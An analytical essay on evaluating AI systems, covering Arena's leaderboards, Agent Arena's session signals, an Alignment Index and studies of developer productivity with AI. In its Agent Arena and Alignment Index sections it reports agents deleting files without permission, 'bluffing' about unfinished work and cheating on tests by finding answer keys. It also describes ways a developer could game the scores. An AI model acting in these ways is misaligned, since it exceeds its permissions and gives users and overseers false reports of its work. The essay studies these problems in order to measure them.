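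On 30 July 2026, two weeks after the factuality score, Arena launched AutoEval, which gives a new model a score before people have voted on it. AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. Arena takes prompts and answers from its platform and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model then scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new model's answer. Arena treats these probabilities as votes and combines them with the human votes on other models. The process takes less than an hour.

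Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted. To check the method, it trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of models released later. The predicted ranking correlated with the live one at more than 0.98. AutoEval ranked the stronger model higher over 90% of the time for pairs more than 10 points apart, and every time for pairs more than 15 points apart.

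This is impressive for a first estimate, but adjacent models in the November top ten were at most 8 points apart, so Arena's figures don't show that AutoEval could rank them correctly. The figures also come from models that developers had presumably not tuned to score well on AutoEval.

### Optimising against a predictor

A predictor is easier to optimise against than human voters are, mainly because it is fast and inexpensive to run. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a live test, which is what a developer choosing among private variants needs to do. A developer with its own predictor could also train a model directly on the predicted votes.

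Using more prompts also doesn't average out the predictor's mistakes, because if it overrates a certain kind of answer, it does so every time. If its error for each model had a standard deviation of 5 Arena points, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good candidates would score about 12.5 points too high. Later human votes would remove this error, but the developer would already have had the inflated score for its launch.

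Models trained on votes can also do well when people vote on them. On 2 October Arena (2026) reported training image models on 5 million of its votes, together with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the live text-to-image ranking. People voted in that ranking, whereas only an AI judged the results of the Cohere researchers' training experiment. Since Arena's training combined two kinds of reward, it is unclear how much the votes contributed. The result also isn't evidence of gaming, because people who want a picture may reasonably judge it by how much they like it.

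A predictor can also favor answers that people don't. On 30 September, Arena reported that AI judges pick their own answers 70% more often than humans pick those answers. Taken literally, this means a model that wins 40% of human votes would win 68% if it judged its own battles. A developer training against such a judge could raise its model's score by imitating the judge's answers, even if people didn't like the model's answers any more than before.

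Some apparent self-preference may be poor judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that gets a hard question wrong may vote for a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. It therefore compared how often judges wrongly chose their own answers with how often they wrongly chose another model's. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Arena's 70% may shrink under a similar test, though Arena's comparison with human voters measures something different.

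AutoEval should be less prone to this bias, because its reward model is trained on human votes and doesn't write answers. In Arena's tests, it predicted votes 8 to 10% more accurately than general-purpose AI judges such as GPT-5. But a model that predicts votes well will also reproduce voters' preference for long or agreeable answers. Arena could look for gaming by publishing each model's AutoEval score beside its later live score. If one developer's models regularly scored lower once people voted, that developer had probably tuned them to score well on AutoEval.

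### Paid by the developers it ranks

Arena now earns its money from companies, including the developers on its leaderboard. It launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025. LMArena (2026) announced in January that the service's annualised run rate had passed $30 million in December, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. On 29 June 2026, Angelopoulos announced that the rate had passed $100 million within eight months of launch.

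A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. According to Constantin, Angelopoulos told the news site TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, so the income doesn't recur the way subscription income does.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), customers receive samples of the underlying user feedback along with a score, so that they can verify the results. They could also use the samples to learn what voters like. Angelopoulos said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, companies that help developers refine their models after initial training.

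This business gives Arena a reason to keep large developers happy. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies whose bonds they rate pay their fees. If developers pay to test unreleased variants, a strict limit on variants would reduce Arena's sales, and publishing the scores of failed variants might drive customers away. Arena has adopted neither recommendation. It allowed private testing in March 2024, well before it had anything to sell, so revenue can't have been the original reason for the policy, but Arena now has more to lose by changing the rules.

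Angelopoulos defends Arena as "a free and independent platform" that evaluates developers' models "transparently and openly". When it became a company in 2025, Arena promised to keep its evaluations "rigorous, neutral, and community-driven". It publishes its ranking code, logs changes to its method and releases part of its data, which it argues lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, because developers would have little use for a ranking that buyers and the press no longer trusted.

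Outsiders can use the open code to check how votes become scores, but not whether customers influence the rules for private tests, the choice of models for battles or the decision to retire a model. They also can't recalculate the full ranking from a fraction of the votes.

The factuality score is modest evidence in Arena's favour, because it lowers the scores of several models from Google, one of the companies LMArena named. But it tends to help OpenAI and xAI, which LMArena also named, and visitors see it only if they switch it on. Arena could address some of the concern by stating beside each model whether its developer is a customer.

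## Agent Arena: ranking models by how working sessions go

On 4 June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks agents by how their sessions with users go, rather than by people's choices between two answers. Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps by using tools, for example to search the web, write files or run programs. The user works with one agent in each session.

The tasks look more like work than most chat prompts do. In one week around the launch, Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research at 10.8% and planning at 10.6%. Requests included a sports TV schedule site and an autopilot for an underwater vehicle. In most opening messages, people assigned a whole job instead of asking for advice.

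### The five signals

At launch, Arena took five measurements, which it calls signals, from the record of each session:

| Signal | What Arena measured at launch |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether messages with explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
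| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after a command-line error, with an extra penalty for giving up |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist |

Bash is the program the agent uses to run commands on its computer. The first three signals depend on what the user does, and the last two depend on the computer's output.

LMArena also mentioned file downloads and retries in the changelog entry announcing the ranking, but neither was among the five scored signals. Downloads would be hard to interpret, since someone may download a file to use it or to find out what is wrong with it.

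### How the signals become one percentage

Arena assigns a model to each session at random. Without this step, a model that people chose for difficult jobs would look worse than one they chose for easy jobs. With it, differences in average results come from the models, apart from chance. For each signal, the model's effect is its average result minus the average across all models:

$$\text{effect}_k = E[Y \mid \text{model } k] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} E[Y \mid \text{model } j]$$

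Y is a session's result on one signal, E means the average, and K is the number of models. Arena also corrects for drawing some models more often than others and gives recent sessions more weight. The headline score, "net improvement", was the plain average of the five effects.

A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the ranking. If four models succeed on 50, 60, 70 and 80% of tasks, the average is 65% and the best model scores +15. If a fifth model joins and succeeds on 90%, the average rises to 70% and the former leader drops to +10, even though its success rate hasn't changed. This effect probably explains part of the drop in Claude Fable 5 (High)'s score, from +12.0% in the ranking Arena (2026) published on 13 August to +8.9% in the week of 5 to 11 October. Arena had added several strong models in between, though it had also changed one of the signals.

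The October figures come from IT之家 (ITHome, 2026), which lists three of the five signals for each model. The headline score is a plain average, so the last column can be calculated from the others. All figures are percentages.

| Rank | Model | Net improvement | Confirmed success | Praise vs complaint | Steerability | Sum of the other two signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 15.5 | 17.3 | 36.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
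| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 14.3 | 13.9 | 33.7 | 10.0 | 14 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 13.1 | 12.1 | 38.5 | 8.9 | 6 |
| 8 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 9.3 | 15.6 | 40.6 | 11.6 | −22 |

Praise vs complaint supplies nearly half of the leader's score. Because the score is a plain average, a signal on which models differ by 30 points affects their order far more than one on which they differ by less than a point, as leading models do on tool hallucination. Praise vs complaint is also noisy, with a margin of ±20.6 points for the leader. It worries me most of the five signals because a warm or flattering agent may get more thanks for the same work. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up clicks on GPT-4o is a reason to expect this.

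Gemini 4 Argon had the best praise score in the top ten and did nearly as well as anyone on the other two user signals, but it came eighth because of the two signals in the last column. IT之家 reports a tool hallucination figure of only 0.18% for it, so almost all of the −22 must come from bash recovery. If the last two signals had added up to zero, Argon would have scored 13.6% and come third. Arena replaced the bash recovery rule on 12 October, the day after that week ended.

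### Steerability and the reward for making mistakes

Until 30 September, steerability measured how often an agent fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. An agent got no credit for getting things right the first time. According to the LMArena changelog, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to "pass".

The share of its mistakes that a model fixes goes up if the extra mistakes are easy to fix, which is likely with a careless model. Having more mistakes to fix doesn't raise the rate by itself. Suppose two models each take 1,000 turns (one turn is one reply by the agent). The careful model makes only 20 mistakes, most of them difficult to fix, and fixes 12 (60%). The careless model makes 200, mostly slips such as a wrong file name, and fixes 160 (80%).

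| | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes the user corrects | 20 | 200 |
| Fixed straight away | 12 | 160 |
| Not fixed straight away | 8 | 40 |
| **Old rule:** share of corrections that worked | 60% | 80% |
| **New rule (simplified):** turns minus penalties, as a share of turns | 96.4% | 72.0% |

The old rule ranks the careless model first, although its users corrected it ten times as often and got five times as many failed fixes.

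The new rule scores every turn that Arena can judge, and counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single correction that the agent resolves immediately. The table uses made-up penalties of 1 point for each mistake and 2 more if the first fix fails. The careful model loses 20 + 16 = 36 points and the careless one loses 200 + 80 = 280. Other penalties would give the same order, because the careful model has fewer mistakes and fewer failed first fixes.

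The old rule would also have been easy to exploit. If a developer had taught the careful model to make 100 trivial mistakes and fix each one when asked, its score would have risen from 60% to 93% (112 out of 120).

### Bash recovery and the sessions it left out

Bash recovery had the same flaw. It covered only sessions where a command had failed, so an agent that never made an error got no credit. It also counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery. If a program crashed and the agent then listed the files in a folder, the listing counted, even though the program still didn't work.

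The rules for spotting failures were unreliable too. They flagged some searches that correctly found nothing, and missed errors when the agent chained several commands together. Since 12 October, an AI judge has assessed what each command was for, what happened, what caused any error and whether the agent fixed it within the same call. Arena renamed the signal "bash reliability" and now scores failures per command. Many models' scores shifted after these changes.

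Both flaws undermined the random assignment. Arena assigns models to sessions at random, but the model influences whether a session contains a mistake. The careful model may make its few mistakes in its hardest sessions, while the careless model also makes mistakes in plenty of easy ones. Comparing only the sessions with mistakes therefore brings back the unfairness that random assignment was supposed to remove.

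The new rules are an improvement because they also count the good sessions, but scoring failures per command leaves a smaller loophole. An agent with 10 failures in 100 commands could halve its 10% failure rate by running 100 more pointless commands that always work.

### From percentages to points

Arena changed the method again on 18 November and introduced an index on a points scale. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. It lists four signals: task completion, praise vs complaint, steerability and bash reliability.

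Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) leads that index with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (Max). But on task completion alone, Fable comes second, 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) and only 4 ahead of Opus, so most of its lead must come from the other three signals. Someone who cares mainly about task completion might reasonably choose a different model, especially since a typical task costs $33.11 and takes an hour with Fable, versus $8.60 and 26 minutes with Opus.

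These scores also apply to models running in Arena's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Developers' products use other harnesses. Arena (2026) tested 21 combinations of coding model and harness and found that the choice of harness could change the cost considerably, even when success rates were similar.

### The Alignment Index

An agent can also do something the user never asked for, or lie about what it has done. On 8 October Arena launched the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists its three signals:

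- **Unauthorised actions**, such as deleting files without permission.
- **False attribution**, which presumably means crediting a statement or decision to someone or something it didn't come from.
- **Deceptive completion**, where an agent presents work as finished when it isn't. Claiming to have run checks that it never ran would be an example.

Arena had already noticed the last problem in June, when it described agents "bluffing" by leaving part of a job undone and presenting the result as complete. Bluffing can raise an agent's confirmed success, because a user who is fooled may click "approve". Catching it requires comparing the agent's claims with the record of what it did. With 90,000 sessions to check, Arena presumably uses an AI judge for this, as it does for bash failures. If so, the index's accuracy is limited by the judge's.

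GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models at launch. Arena found that alignment improved from one generation of models to the next, but that even leading models failed in serious ways.

Grok's high rank is surprising given its result on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that measures how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 78% for Grok, without naming the version, and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Both results may be right, because ordinary users rarely leave an answer key where an agent can find it, so an agent that would cheat on a test may have little opportunity to cheat in Arena's sessions. A good score on the Alignment Index therefore doesn't show how an agent would behave if it had more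 chances to cheat.

Arena has since run a more controlled test of a different risk, whether agents carry out dangerous requests. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), it took 735 such requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to each of 15 open-weight models, in an isolated environment without internet access. Other AI models scored the results. The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Some agents started the task before writing a refusal, which a ranking based on the final message would miss.

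### Better than another model, or better than working alone

Agent Arena's signals measure usefulness more directly than a vote on two chat answers does. Having to correct an agent three times wastes the user's time, and a program that won't run is a failure whatever the user thinks of the agent's tone. The user also has a job to finish, so they are more likely to notice when something doesn't work.

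However, the signals miss mistakes that nobody notices during the session. If an agent builds a financial model with a wrong formula, the user may thank it and approve the task, then find the error a month later or never. The signals also leave out the time people spend checking the work after the session.

A more basic limit is that "net improvement" means improvement over the average model, not over working without AI. Suppose a report takes someone an hour to write alone, 70 minutes with agent A and 90 minutes with agent B, because both agents need so much correcting. Agent A would probably get a positive score and agent B a negative one, although both made the person slower. The signals can't measure team uplift, which is how much better people perform with an AI system than without it.

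Adding a group of people who work unaided wouldn't be enough to fix this, because most of the signals are meaningless without an agent to praise, correct or approve. The two groups would need a shared measure, such as the time taken or the quality of the finished work as rated by a judge who doesn't know who had help.

### Has anyone tuned a model for it?

There is no public evidence that an outside developer has tuned a model for Agent Arena's signals. The ranking is only six months old, and Arena has changed its rules three times, which makes it harder to tune for.

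Tuning an agent for confirmed success would not be hard, though. Suppose an agent does 70 out of 100 tasks well, and 10% of satisfied users click approve while 50% of dissatisfied users click disapprove. That gives 7 approvals and 15 disapprovals. If Arena counts only tasks where the user clicked, confirmed success is 32%. Now suppose the developer trains the agent to end each job with "If this works for you, please press approve", and 40% of satisfied users do so. Confirmed success rises to 65%, even though the agent's work is no better.

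Arena itself is the clearest case of a company using the score to promote its own product. It offers a router called Max, which passes each request to a suitable model. On 12 October Arena advertised a new version of Max that "achieves frontier performance in Agent Arena" at 37% lower cost than top models. Arena now sets the rules for a ranking that it also uses in its advertising. This doesn't show that Arena tuned Max to exploit the signals, and sending easy jobs to cheaper models is useful to users.

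## When people's ratings and their measured performance disagree

Agent Arena's signals can't measure team uplift. A simple alternative would be to ask users how much the system helps them, but their answers are useful only if they can tell. Researchers have checked this mostly with programmers, because they can test whether the code works and time how long it took. People's beliefs or preferences often didn't match their performance.

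### RealHumanEval

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with 243 programmers, 80% of them computer science students. Participants had 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could from a pool of 17. One group worked without AI. The others had either autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, or a chat window beside the editor. The study used seven models from OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's CodeLlama family. Participants could run their code against test cases, so they soon knew whether it worked.

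People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The table combines the chat and autocomplete versions of each model, except for GPT-4o, which people used only in chat.

| Model | Change in time per task | Helpfulness rating (1 to 10) | Autocomplete suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 5.09 | 15% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 3.3 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | −60 seconds | 6.9 | – |
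| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 4.19 | 9% |

CodeLlama-34b saved people about a minute per task but got the lowest rating, below the smaller CodeLlama-7b, which saved no time. The rank correlation between time saved and rating is zero across these four models, which are far too few to show that the two are unrelated in general.

The time savings are also uncertain, since only GPT-3.5's were statistically significant. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people solved. GPT-4o came out later, so its group wasn't randomly assigned. Its rating also benefits from a general preference for chat, which participants rated as much more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with both.

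The comparison between the two CodeLlama chat models is more convincing. People using the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster (95% interval 2.8 to 38.7%), but they copied code from 27% of its replies, compared with 29% for the smaller model. This may be because the larger model took about 10 seconds to reply instead of 5. Its users complained about the delay more often, though the delay didn't measurably slow their work. But on SEAL Showdown, voters preferred answers that took longer to load, so a delay may annoy people more when they are trying to finish a task.

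Each participant used only one model, so the study doesn't directly test Arena's votes, which compare two answers side by side. But it shows that people can be dissatisfied with an assistant that speeds them up.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

The opposite mistake appeared a year later in a randomised trial by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

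Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the flip, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for afterwards.

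The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the change in time as

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

so a negative value means that AI saved time. They adjusted for how long the developers had expected each task to take, because the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks. Without this adjustment the slowdown would have been 34%.

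| Source of the estimate | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers believed that AI had reduced the time they needed by a fifth, but it had increased it by nearly that much. With only 16 people, the measured slowdown is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown were 2%, the developers' estimate would be wrong by 22 percentage points. METR (2025) considered the finding that people estimated poorly more robust than the slowdown itself.

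Suppose a developer finishes a task with AI in 119 minutes. If they think AI saved 20% of the time, they must believe the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. By the trial's average, it would have taken 100. The developer can be right about the 119 minutes and still be wrong about AI's effect, because nobody observed how long the task would have taken without it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects and produced unreliable code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

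The remaining factor that probably contributed to the slowdown was developers' overoptimism about AI. They didn't have to use AI on tasks where it was allowed, so they could have avoided much of the lost time if they had known when it would slow them down.

### The slowdown is out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported these estimates:

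| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the real time saving is probably larger. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to refuse.

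Between 30 and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 27%, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial measures 5%.

This assumes that developers know which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that. If they often guess wrong, holding back tasks distorts the measured time saving less. But AI's effect seems to vary between tasks and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the new data, estimates speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with METR's overall figure of 6%.

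Of the tasks they did submit, some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those. Developers who used several agents also had trouble reporting their time. If someone gives an agent a job, works on something else for an hour and then spends five minutes checking the result, it isn't obvious whether the job took five minutes or 65.

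METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Under the last option, developers couldn't hold back tasks they wanted to do with AI, but even more of them might refuse to take part. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but describes its trial as very weak evidence of how much. Neither trial covers the much stronger models released since then.

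### Faster work and more valuable work

People's estimates of how much AI helps them have meanwhile grown. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times.

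Both kinds of answer can be honest, because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose an analyst works eight hours a day. With AI, she builds an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten, and spends the other seven hours on her usual analysis at her usual speed. Without AI, the day's output would have taken 17 hours, so she can truthfully say she works about twice as fast. But she would never have spent ten hours on the chart, and if it is only slightly useful, her day's work is hardly more valuable than before. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) therefore separates the gain on old tasks, the gain in value and the gain on new tasks.

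METR also has reasons to doubt the estimates of value. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may be more realistic because they know about the 2025 trial, or they may be overcorrecting. Their work may also differ from other respondents' work. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

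Estimates based on records of what people did with AI can also overstate the gain. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate how much time Claude Code had saved them in January. On the tasks where they used it, the estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a rough upper limit on their real productivity gain, because the estimate leaves out work done without Claude Code and people may use the tool for tasks that matter little.

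In the highest recent self-reports, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Scores on a benchmark index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

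These figures don't contradict each other, since the pace of a company's research depends on more than how much each employee produces. AI is clearly helping Anthropic, but the figure of 12 doesn't measure how fast the company is progressing. Outsiders can't examine the case closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

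### More code than finished software

Counting what people produce avoids relying on their opinions, but the result depends heavily on what is counted. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

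| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. A developer who looks at the growing amount of code could easily conclude that AI has made them several times as productive.

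Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output X of the stage before with human effort H:

$$Y = \left(aX^{\rho} + (1-a)H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose both inputs have equal weight (a = 0.5) and start at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises the stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more.

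This was not a randomised trial, so developers may have adopted AI just as they started a busy period. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They also had no direct measure of quality, so a release that was much better than the previous one would still count as a single release.

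Researchers looked for signs of better or more useful software in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

Company records show a similar pattern. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After the companies introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which teams finished planned tasks and features didn't change significantly. Reviewing also became slower, with the average time from submitting a change to merging it growing from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

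These results also make it risky to estimate productivity from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

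### When people judge correctly

In METR's first trial, developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about the difference AI made. Their forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they couldn't.

Developers may misjudge how AI affects their speed because they see how long each task took with AI or without it, but never both. Comparing different tasks doesn't help much, because their lengths vary widely. Each developer in the trial did about 15 tasks. If eight were with AI and eight without, and the standard deviation of task times equaled their average, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 50% of the average time. Reducing that to 10% would require 200 tasks of each kind. Even a developer who accurately recorded every task time would therefore struggle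 to notice a 19% slowdown from their own work.

Judgements seem to be better when people can check the result. In RealHumanEval, the acceptance rate for autocomplete was a poor guide to time saved, partly because programmers often accept a suggestion to look at it and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore also checked whether accepted code was still in the file after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Programmers kept code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the models' ranking by time saved. This measure records what programmers did after looking at the code more closely, whereas their ratings also reflected annoyances such as slow replies.

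Expertise is less reliable protection. The developers in METR's trial were experts on their own projects and still misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points. Knowledge helps people judge whether an answer is right, as it did when SciArena's researchers penalised citations that didn't support a claim, but it doesn't show them how well they would have done without the answer. People also don't reliably notice when advice makes them act worse. Participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

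None of these studies varied feedback, checkability and expertise separately, so we can only guess how much each one matters relative to the others. Researchers could test the role of feedback by using METR's design and telling half the developers, every few weeks, how long the whole group's tasks were taking with and without AI. If only those developers' estimates moved closer to the measured effect on their later tasks, that would suggest people can learn to judge how much AI helps them, but only with information they can't get from their own work.

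## What a ranking of human-AI teams would have to withstand

Users can't reliably judge how much an AI system helps them, so a ranking of that help would have to compare people's results with and without AI. Researchers have proposed several ways to score people and AI together, but as of November 2026 there seems to be no public ranking of AI systems by how much they improve people's results.

### Proposals and first attempts

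Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, called for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve tasks together. They want evaluations to steer developers towards helping people instead of replacing them. Under the plan in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, an organiser has to specify who takes part, what interface they use and how to score the result. The performance of a team using system i is

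$$Y = f_i(K, L)$$

where K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the score of people working alone, and setting L to zero gives the AI's score alone. The formula also lets an organiser ask what another ten minutes of someone's time would add. The lab suggests leaderboards for human-AI teams, but it was still preparing its own evaluations in November 2026.

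*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech et al., 2026) sketches a first test in software engineering. Participants would try to fix real problems from open-source projects, either alone, alongside an AI, or with an AI that works separately, and the AI would also try the problems alone. The organisers would record how many problems each group solved, how long it took, and whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. Kulveit and colleagues cite Arena as proof that a leaderboard can crowdsource its human participants, but an Arena visitor can vote within a minute or two, while fixing a real software problem can take hours.

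Such trials are needed because an AI's own score may not predict how well people do with it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this by turning 396 exam questions into conversations between users and two AI models. The models' accuracy when answering alone did not predict the accuracy of the people using them.

Existing studies measure parts of what a ranking would need. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed 667 people solving reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, raised it by 23. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shared workspace where a person and an agent can both act at any time. With the best collaborative agents, real users preferred the team's result to a lone agent's in 86% of travel-planning tasks, 74%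 of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews. That comparison has no group of people working without AI, so it doesn't measure how much the agents improved people's work.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a ranking of assistants, but it doesn't test them with people. A weaker language model acts as the worker and receives written advice from the model under test, and other language models judge the finished work. The model that did a task best by itself also gave the best advice on only two of seven tasks. On three tasks, the worker did better with no advice than with advice from any model. These results may not hold for people, who can ignore bad advice more easily than a weak model can.

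### Uplift and synergy

The two simplest scores for a team use three averages on the same tasks. T is the score of people working with the AI, H is the score of people alone, and A is the score of the AI alone. Team uplift is

$$U = T - H$$

and synergy is the team's lead over the better of its two members:

$$S = T - \max(H, A)$$

Researchers don't use these words consistently. Riedl and Weidmann, for example, use "synergy" for gains over people working alone, which count as uplift by this definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some organisations define uplift as any improvement from access to AI, and others use it only for help with harmful tasks.

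The first two rows of the table are invented. The other two come from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people classified hotel reviews as real or fake and identified birds in photographs.

| Case | H | A | T | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 50 | 80 | 82 | 32 | 2 |
| System Y | 50 | 55 | 75 | 25 | 20 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 14 | −4 |
| Bird photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 | 9 | 9 |

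System X has more uplift than system Y, but most of that uplift comes from X's lead over people when it works alone. Whenever the AI outperforms people, uplift equals synergy plus the AI's lead. X's 32 points of uplift are 2 points of synergy and 30 of lead, while Y's 25 are 20 points of synergy and 5 of lead. With the hotel reviews, people did better with the AI than without it, but the AI would have done best alone.

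The right score depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the best result should choose X, because 82 is higher than 75. If every system is tested on the same tasks and against the same comparison group, H is the same for all of them, so ranking by uplift gives the same order as ranking by T. Synergy better measures whether a system makes good use of what people know. It also shows whether their time is worth spending. X's users, for example, add only two points to what X scores alone.

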